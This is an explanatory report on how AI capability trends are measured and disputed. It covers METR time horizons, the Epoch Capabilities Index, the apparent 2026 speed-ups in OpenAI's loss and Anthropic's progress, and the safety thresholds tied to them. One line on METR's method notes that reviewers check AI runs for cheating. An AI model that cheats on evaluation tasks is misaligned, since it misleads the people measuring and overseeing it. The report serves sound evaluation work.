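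Sparse checkpoints can make separate events look simultaneous. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a model that seemed to improve at using contexts of every length at once, while a modified version improved at one length after another. The paper notes that the first model changed later in training, when checkpoints were further apart, which may be why its improvements seemed to coincide. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) tested Pythia models only every 30,000 steps, about a fifth of the run, so any changes between two consecutive tests could look simultaneous.

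A smooth line through a few checkpoints is equally weak evidence of gradual learning. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) used eight checkpoints and states that its measure of how directly a model progressed is not a claim about smoothness between them.

More frequent measurement can show whether a change was sudden or gradual. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a 360-million-parameter model after each of 50 steps of additional training. On one test sentence, the score barely changed for nine steps and then jumped in a single step by about 34 times the average change per step. On another, it changed gradually. If the researchers had tested only at the start and the end, the plot for each sentence would have been a straight line between two scores.

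## Capability trends over time and the choice of vertical axis

Released models, like the checkpoints of a training run, are a few points on a line that nobody can observe in full. Trends over time are also hard to measure because no single benchmark suits every model. Questions that distinguished 2020 models from one another are trivial for 2026 models, and the 2020 models would score zero on today's hardest tests. Most claims about long-run acceleration therefore rest on two measures built to cover the whole range, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

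### How METR computes a time horizon

METR needs tasks that take people very different amounts of time. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the original set combined three suites of software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. SWAA supplies the shortest tasks, HCAST most of the longer ones, and RE-Bench a few long problems in AI research. A later version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describe the five-step procedure.

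1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, typically about four times in total. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The time at which this curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
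5. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and fits a trend line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 3 has the form

*log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t,*

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time in minutes, α reflects the model's ability and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = α/β. A model with α = 4 and β = 0.5 has a time horizon of 2⁸, or 256 minutes. The same curve crosses 80% at about 37 minutes. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but since both numbers come from one curve, the second is not an independent check on the first.

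### A straight line and an upward sweep

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's current estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. These two figures imply 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, but this is only a rough check on the trend because they come from different sets of tasks.

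This steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis that ends at 27 hours, it curves steeply upward at the right-hand edge, where growth in the last 3.6 months takes up half the height. Everything more than a year old lies in the bottom tenth.

Nguyen and Fithian stress that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the exponential trend is a finding rather than a product of the method. For models from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve or a straight line on a linear axis.

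The shape of the trend is less certain in more recent data. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. The curves matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A METR researcher replied that data from older models, going back to GPT-2 in 2019, would rule out some of the four, and that the best candidates are a straight line on the logarithmic axis and a curve that bends slightly upward from it. Those two would still diverge considerably over several years.

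The November update also covers tasks that are harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a 27-hour horizon applies only to tasks with checkable answers.

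### How readers misread the graph

The graph has spread far beyond the people who know how METR makes it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting screenshots of it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. In a note from METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, listed conclusions the evidence doesn't support.

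The hours in a 27-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Many readers mistakenly think the figure means that a model can work alone for 27 hours, but models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

Another mistake is to treat the horizon as a limit below which a model reliably succeeds. Even *METR Time Horizons* loosely describes it as the longest task a model can complete. A model fails about half the tasks at its horizon and completes some that are longer. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who wants to delegate a two-hour job would need to know which group it belongs to, and they can't learn this from the horizon.

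METR's human task times are closer to a new hire's than to an experienced employee's, because its contractors come to each task without background knowledge. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the contractors on tasks taken from METR's code, so the "length" of a task depends on who does it.

Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported for real internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those reported. A constant 33-fold gap would lower the line on a logarithmic axis by about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the current pace,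 without changing its slope. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, progress on real work has a longer doubling time, which is a more serious problem for forecasts than a fixed gap.

Finally, readers treat the individual points as more precise than they are. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of each interval is more than eleven times the bottom, a difference of about a year of progress at the current pace. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but Kwa sees little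 point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last record.

### How much the modelling choices matter

Most errors in the human times move the whole line up or down and barely affect its slope. For example, METR averages the human times using the geometric mean. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would make METR's tasks about 25% longer overall. If every horizon rises by 25%, the doubling time stays the same.

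*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the trend by carrying the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If it had, long tasks would look too short, and the slope of the trend could change.

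In a 2026 note, METR described a mistake in its regularization, a technique that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve. Correcting it cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. For a 12-hour horizon, a 20% cut is more than two hours on a linear axis, but about five weeks of progress at the current pace. The correction was smaller for older models, so it also slightly reduced the slope of the trend.

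Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When they estimated the relationship from the data instead, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A model that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps have the same height on METR's graph. Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

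The flat stretch is far below current horizons, but new tasks could introduce another. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with Time Horizon 1.1, and the November update added longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate on longer tasks. If difficulty barely rose between 20 and 100 hours, for instance, a modest improvement in the models would make horizons rise sharply.

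### How Epoch estimates its index

The ECI doesn't use human times, and it can compare models that have never taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

*score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),*

where *C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is the standard S-curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. One unit above that, it scores 73% if α_b is 1 and 88% if α_b is 2.

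Suppose model A scores 73% on an old benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Its capability is then 1. If A scores 27% on a newer benchmark with the same slope, the newer benchmark's difficulty must be 2. Model B, which has no score on the old benchmark, scores 50% on the new one, so its capability is 2. The two models can be compared on one scale because A has scores on both benchmarks.

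Ho and colleagues solved for all these values at once by minimizing the squared errors between predicted and actual scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so they set both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The public index uses a different unit, which puts GPT-5 at 150 but doesn't change the shape of the trend.

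The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly in a straight line. That looks much calmer than METR's linear graph, but the two measures are closely related. Ho and colleagues converted one to the other with the formula

*time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58).*

The estimated time horizon is about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's 4 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so a steady rise in the ECI corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every four months. Someone who finds the ECI graph reassuring and the linear time-horizon graph alarming is reacting mostly to the choice of vertical axis.

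### Rankings and equal steps

A measure only has to rank two models correctly to show which is better. To show that progress is speeding up, it also needs equal steps, so that a rise from 10 to 20 means as much improvement as a rise from 50 to 60. The Celsius scale has equal steps, but a league table does not, because the gap between first and second place may be much larger than the gap between second and third.

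| Measure | What equal steps have in common |
|---|---|
| Rank among released models | The same number of models overtaken |
| Benchmark score | The same number of extra questions answered |
| ECI | The same distance along an assumed S-curve |
| Time horizon, linear axis | The same number of extra human hours |
| Time horizon, logarithmic axis | The same multiple of human time |

The size of a gain on the ECI depends on the S-curve that Ho and colleagues chose. With a slope of 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% counts as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but make the second gain larger or smaller than the first. The models would usually stay in the same order, but a straight trend could become a bent one. The same concern applies to the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index.

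Steps in ability have a clearer meaning if every question separates models equally sharply. Psychologists use the Rasch model for this case, in which one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. If the factor is 3, a one-unit gain raises a model's odds from 1:1 to 3:1 on an easy question and from 1:9 to 1:3 on a hard one. The ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, so the factor differs between benchmarks.

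Rasch scores and pretraining loss both have exact units, but neither measures how much more useful or dangerous a model has become. Rasch scores measure the odds of answering a particular set of questions correctly, and pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text.

### The case against any vertical axis

An August 2026 EA Forum post argues that AI capability has no good vertical axis. Its main example uses METR's corrected time horizons for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which are 293 and 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, the 426-minute gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI, up to and including Opus 4.5.

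Any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in all its previous history. That conclusion is absurd only if each additional minute is assumed to represent the same gain in ability. On a logarithmic axis, the same step is 1.3 doublings, which is about the increase expected in under five months at the current trend.

The logarithmic axis also matches a simpler measure, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. That share rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the model's time horizon, by about six percentage points per doubling. By that rule, Opus 4.6 completed roughly eight percentage points more of the tasks than Opus 4.5. The match is close because every model attempts nearly the same tasks, so the number it completes largely determines where METR's fitted curve crosses 50%. Exponential growth in time horizons is therefore nearly the same result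 as steady growth in scores on tasks whose lengths are spread evenly across a logarithmic scale.

The exponential trend may, on this argument, have more to do with how long tasks take people than with AI. As tasks get harder, the time people need tends to multiply. A child who hasn't learned the multiplication tables may take many times as long over them as an adult, and the adult may need weeks for a problem that takes a doctoral student an hour, but we wouldn't usually say the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, steady progress in a model's ability will produce exponential growth in its time horizon.

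Nguyen and Fithian's results partly support the logarithmic axis. They estimated task difficulty from the models' successes and failures, and outside the flat stretch, each doubling of human time added a similar amount of difficulty. On METR's tasks, equal multiples of time therefore usually represent roughly equal gains in the odds of success. According to the EA Forum argument, such a scale is possible but does not measure capability in general, and METR's data cannot settle whether that is right.

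An employer might prefer the linear axis because labour is paid by the hour, so a model that can replace 12 hours of work may be worth more than twice as much as one that can replace five. Forecasters can predict when models will complete month-long software tasks from a stable trend in time horizons, without measuring capability itself. Statements such as "AI capability is growing exponentially" and "AI capability has doubled" are the hardest to defend, because they require a unit of capability that nobody has defined.

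### Did the measures create the 2024 trend break?

Both measures show faster progress from 2024. METR's doubling time fell from the original seven months to about half that. Ho and colleagues found that the ECI's slope rose by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. If the two measures share a flaw, as proposed in the EA Forum argument, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would normally be.

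METR's short tasks come from the SWAA suite, and its longer ones come mostly from HCAST. An HCAST task involves many small steps that must all succeed, so HCAST may separate models more sharply, for the same reason that exact-match scores rise steeply. Suppose a year of steady progress adds 5 percentage points to the score while models are working through the short tasks, and 10 once they reach the long ones. The slope of the trend line will double where the suites meet, even though the models improved at a constant rate. METR's scores did start rising faster close to that point, when models could complete about a quarter of the tasks.

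One odd result suggests that the join affects the estimates. Changing Opus 4.6's failures on tasks of a few seconds to successes lowers its horizon, which is measured in hours, by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

The proposed flaw in the ECI is similar. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The ECI gives each benchmark a slope for how sharply it separates models, but regularization pulls these slopes closer together. On average, the newer benchmarks' slopes are about 1.5 times those of older ones with regularization and about 2 times without it. If the higher ratio is correct, the index would exaggerate gains on the newer benchmarks by roughly a third. That could explain part of a 95% increase in the slope of the ECI trend over time, but not most of it.

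Ho and colleagues' scores suggest that reasoning models have improved faster than other recent models, whereas sharper benchmarks should stretch the differences within both groups. Between the non-reasoning models GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4.5 (February 2025), the gain was 0.49 units, or about 0.25 a year. Between the reasoning models o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), it was 0.37 units, or nearly 0.6 a year. Two pairs of models are thin evidence, and the objection survives in another form, because if new benchmarks mostly test reasoning, the index will favour reasoning models even when every slope is right.

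Nguyen and Fithian plotted AI models' ability scores without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost coincide with the logarithms of METR's horizons, so a break in one series must also appear in the other. Errors in converting difficulty to human time therefore can't be the main cause of such a break. But their statistical model assumes that all tasks distinguish equally sharply between stronger and weaker AI models, so it doesn't test the objection about the join.

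Errors in the human completion times for the longest tasks are another possible cause, because most of those times are only estimates. Over two years, a doubling time of 3.5 months produces 6.9 doublings. If METR had overestimated the long tasks twofold relative to the short ones, the true number would be 5.9, and the doubling time 4.1 months. The overestimate would have to be about elevenfold to bring the doubling time back to seven months.

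### Epoch's case for a real acceleration

Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up on three of four measures comes from testing how well different curves forecast later results. Its researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data, used it to predict how later models would perform, then added one more observation and repeated the test. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the next six months. This penalizes a curve that fits noise in the earlier data, which a simple comparison of fits would reward.

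Separate lines for reasoning and ordinary models did best, and they may also explain why Ho and colleagues dated the break to April 2024, months before the first reasoning models. Their trend line could bend but not jump. If the true trend jumped and then rose faster, their line would have to bend early to reach the later points. Given their two slopes, a jump of only 0.14 units in September 2024 would move the apparent break back to April.

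Ho and colleagues' test for acceleration is weak evidence by itself. In simulated data without acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and the real data fell just short of its threshold of a twofold increase. They recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

The objection about newer tests also applies to Epoch AI's third accelerating measure, an index of mathematics benchmarks, because only one of its main components predates 2024. The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a single benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, so it doesn't combine old and new tests. It showed no acceleration, as we would expect if the EA Forum argument is right. Epoch AI's alternative explanation is that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. WeirdML also had only about a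 year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break in the trend.

Trends for developers that lag behind the leaders could help distinguish the two explanations. If the join between METR's suites caused the break, each developer's trend should steepen when its models reach the same score, even if they reach it on different dates. If reasoning caused it, the trend should steepen when the developer adopts reasoning, whatever its models score at the time. Until someone makes that comparison, the evidence favours a real acceleration in coding and mathematics, though its size is uncertain. The evidence is much less informative about work whose results are hard to check automatically.

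### Records and release dates

METR and Epoch AI usually plot only models that set a new record when released. This keeps cheap or outdated models from obscuring the frontier, but a line of records can never fall, and it favours models whose measurements are too high by chance. Suppose five models are equally good, and random error in their measured horizons has a standard deviation of half a doubling. The highest of the five measurements will on average be about 50% above the true value. With ten such models, it will be about 70% above, so the record rises just because companies have released more models. The effect is smaller in practice because models' errors are correlated.

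A lucky record score can also create a false jump. Later models that are slightly better may fail to beat it and so never appear on the plot. The line stays flat until a model is good enough to beat the lucky score, and then it rises all at once.

Missing measurements can also make progress look more sudden. METR warns that it can't test every release, so its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. Before the November update, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the models without measured time horizons. If a plot leaves out the middle of three successive models, two moderate gains appear as one large gain.

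To check whether such choices could explain its result, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two assigned a value to every day. If the record rises from 100 to 110 after 100 days, the first daily version stays at 100 and then jumps to 110, while the second rises by 0.1 a day. The smooth version prevents a burst of releases from counting more than a quiet period of the same length. Epoch AI's conclusions held for all four, so release timing probably did not create the 2024 break.

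A single jump can still mislead a forecaster. In January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a record of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. In November, the best public models reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks, which is close to the January forecast, although the change of tasks makes the comparison inexact.

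## Disputed trend breaks of 2026 and the decisions that rest on them

In November 2026, two graphs became part of the debate over how fast AI developers should go. One shows OpenAI's pretraining loss falling about seven times faster than before, and the other shows Anthropic's models improving almost twice as fast as before. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at double the earlier rate of progress, so a difference of a few tenths in a fitted slope could change a decision. Well-informed readers of the same data have disagreed about the shape of the trend or its cause.

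### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI published a chart of the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same held-out code from its own codebase. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that the chart uses natural logarithms. So when log-perplexity falls by 0.022, the typical probability of the right token rises by about 2%, and when it falls by 0.156, the probability rises by about 17%.

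In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight segments to the chart for METR. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the second rate would lower the loss by 0.12, more than the 0.09 from four years at the first.

Cotra and colleagues sensibly left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. OpenAI's chart dates models by release or evaluation, and a developer can evaluate a model well before releasing it, so mixing the two kinds of date could make the last stretch look too steep.

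Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that METR now estimates the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. The ratio varies so much because the earlier slope is close to zero. With the later slope fixed at 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 gives a ratio of four, and one of 0.016 gives almost ten. The evidence that loss fell faster in 2026 is much stronger than the evidence for any particular multiple.

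### What another plot would change

The bend would remain if the vertical scale changed. On an axis of perplexity instead of its logarithm, the line falls by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it, and the ratio of slopes at the break is still 7.1, as it would be under any smooth rescaling. The date of the break is less certain because, with at most 13 models, a curve that steepens gradually over several months could fit about as well as two straight segments.

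The choice of models matters more. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older, and that GPT-4.5 scores about the same as GPT-5.5. The loss must therefore have dropped with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, risen in later models and then dropped again. Rescaling the loss with an increasing function can't remove that reversal, but plotting only record-setting models would. These invented losses follow the same pattern.

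| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | Start of 2023 | 0.60 |
| B, an unusually large model | Start of 2025 | 0.52 |
| C | End of 2025 | 0.60 |
| D | Spring 2026 | 0.52 |
| E | End of 2026 | 0.42 |

A line through A, C and E is flat for three years and then falls by 0.18 in the fourth. A line through the record-setters A, B and E falls by 0.04 a year for two years and by 0.05 a year for the next two, so the break almost disappears. The difference may be smaller in the real figures, since OpenAI tested more models than this. But the record line better shows how good OpenAI's best base model was at each date, and it bends less than METR's.

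Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would help because the slope of a time trend is a product:

*loss per year = (loss per tenfold increase in compute) × (tenfold increases per year).*

If OpenAI held compute nearly constant for a few years and then began to scale up again, the trend over time could bend by any amount while a plot of the same results against scale stayed a single smooth curve. If OpenAI instead found better training methods, the 2026 models would lie below the curve that the older ones follow. GPT-4.5 would also look less odd on the plot against scale, because it was a larger model and would sit further to the right. OpenAI's chart shows only dates, not scale, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

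Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model has a loss of 0.50 per token and a new tokenizer covers the same text with 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises to 0.526 even though the model predicts the text as well as before. An increase of that size would hide more than a year of progress at the pre-2026 rate. It would make the earlier segment too flat and so exaggerate the ratio, but it couldn't have caused the fall after February 2026.

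The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's whole shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted having little held-out data. The test also covers only code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous things developers adjust. Raising that share would probably lower the loss on OpenAI's codebase more than on other text.

### Two years of work arriving at once

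Others accept the bend but dispute what it means. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that delayed work explains most of it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, it is common knowledge in the industry that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once the company solved its problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and use computing power it already had. Outside estimates put a very large training run at three or four months, which fits the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2.

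Such a delay could be enough to produce the break. Suppose OpenAI's research would have lowered the loss by a steady 0.04 a year, but two years' worth of that progress didn't reach any model before 2026. In the four years from the start of 2022, the loss would fall by 0.08, or 0.02 a year. In the next nine months, the delayed 0.08 would arrive together with 0.03 of new progress, a rate of nearly 0.15 a year. The slope would steepen about sevenfold even though research had never sped up. With a delay of one year instead of two, it would steepen about threefold.

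This makes gw's account plausible, but an acceleration caused by AI could produce the same line. GPT-4.5's loss was already much lower in early 2025, which counts against the claim that OpenAI couldn't scale up. But if GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5, part of the fall in 2026 returned OpenAI to a level it had reached a year earlier, which would support gw's account.

gw doesn't claim to be certain, but calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. gw also complains that METR's main plot is clickbait, since many people will see the bend and not read the analysis.

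Future models should help show whether delayed work caused the bend. If it did, the loss should soon fall more slowly again, at about 0.04 a year in the invented case. There is no sign of this slowdown yet, since Mowshowitz sees a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model. But that is only one model, and a backlog could take several releases to clear.

The answer affects OpenAI's proposal, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each developer would commit not to pass a given limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a milestone. If the first limit were 0.1 below the current loss, a developer would reach it in less than eight months with loss falling by 0.156 a year, in two and a half years at 0.04, and in four and a half years at 0.022. The limit would be the same at any slope, so the dispute is about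 how soon the safeguards have to be ready.

Deciding where to put such a limit is a separate problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Falling loss and steady capability scores

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss had been relatively flat in the preceding years, while Anthropic's had kept falling. The companies used different test data, so the curves can't show which has the better base model, but they do suggest that OpenAI's sevenfold figure doesn't hold across the industry.

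In a note of 5 December that Techkoll describes, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR report that the sharp improvement in loss has no matching trend break in two capabilities indexes, the ECI and METR's own MCI. These indexes combine scores from many benchmarks, so they should also show the improvement if better pretraining makes models more capable. Scores from Epoch AI allow a rough early check. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro 155.1 in December and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6 in March 2026. Scores rose at a rate of 14.7 points a year in the first interval and 15.1 in the second, although the second ends only about a month after METR's break in the loss.

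METR's proposed explanation is that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures only how well a model predicts the next token, but on most benchmarks a model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, so it can improve a great deal without predicting any single token better. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 15 points a year, that gap represents about a year and a half of progress. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, the stage of training after pretraining.

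According to METR, the balance between the two factors has varied over time across OpenAI's models. This would explain why capability scores rose while loss stayed flat, but it explains less easily why scores didn't rise faster once loss began to fall. Either gains from the use of output tokens slowed at about the same time, or loss has less influence on the indexes than METR expected. METR offers its explanation only as a possibility, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. Researchers could test it by limiting every model to the same small number of output tokens. If METR is right, scores under that limit should start to rise faster in 2026.

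OpenAI's figures made Mowshowitz more confident that capabilities are accelerating. The flat indexes weaken that inference, at least for the abilities benchmarks cover. They also make it harder to use a loss limit as a proxy for a capability limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that limiting pretraining would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and would also give them time to find better training methods.

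### METR's estimate for Anthropic

A month before its note on the two indexes, METR had reported faster progress in capability scores at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, from August to October 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

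METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

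In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the assessment. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

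Most of these qualifications were lost as the result spread. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", in a sentence that didn't limit the claim to well-specified tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, but METR had used that range for results that wouldn't surprise it and had calculated a different interval for the AECI.

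### A threshold on the slope

The ratio matters because the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two conditions. The rate of progress must double, and AI, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains, the first condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.

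In early November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's report and the policy's text that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted parts.

METR's ratio of 1.9 is slightly below two, but METR didn't estimate exactly the quantity that the policy specifies. The words "observe or expect" favour Cotra's reading. If progress is still speeding up, the current rate is higher than the average since October 2025, and the rate Anthropic expects next is higher still. The baseline favours the opposite reading, because it is the fastest sustained earlier rate, not the average. Suppose the AECI rose by an average of 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 28.5 in the year after, a ratio of 1.9. If the fastest sustained earlier rate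 was 17 points a year, the policy's ratio is under 1.7.

Anthropic's wording raised a similar problem. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that its progress might plausibly exceed a factor of two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a ratio of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

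METR was right about the wording, because nobody can measure these slopes precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.3 Codex an ECI score of 156.2, with an interval from 153.7 to 159.7. If the first and last scores of the year that gained 28.5 points could each be off by up to 3 points, the true gain could be anywhere from 22.5 to 34.5 points, which is 1.5 to 2.3 times the rate of 15 points a year.

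Anthropic's models could cross the threshold without being catastrophically dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also considers it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the company's early warning threshold.

### Redrawing the AECI graph

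Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), worried that METR's AECI graph framed the data too strongly, and in *dprkay's Shortform* used Claude to redraw it in several ways. The first redrawn version removed the trend lines. This was a reasonable precaution given the erratic effect of fitted lines in the economists' experiment, but readers must then judge a slope ratio by eye, which is hard with scattered points.

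Other versions showed only public models, only Opus models, or only the largest family available at each date (Opus, then Mythos). dprkay also drew new trend lines without the smaller Sonnet models, expecting a substantial jump when Mythos arrived and a moderate acceleration afterwards. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well.

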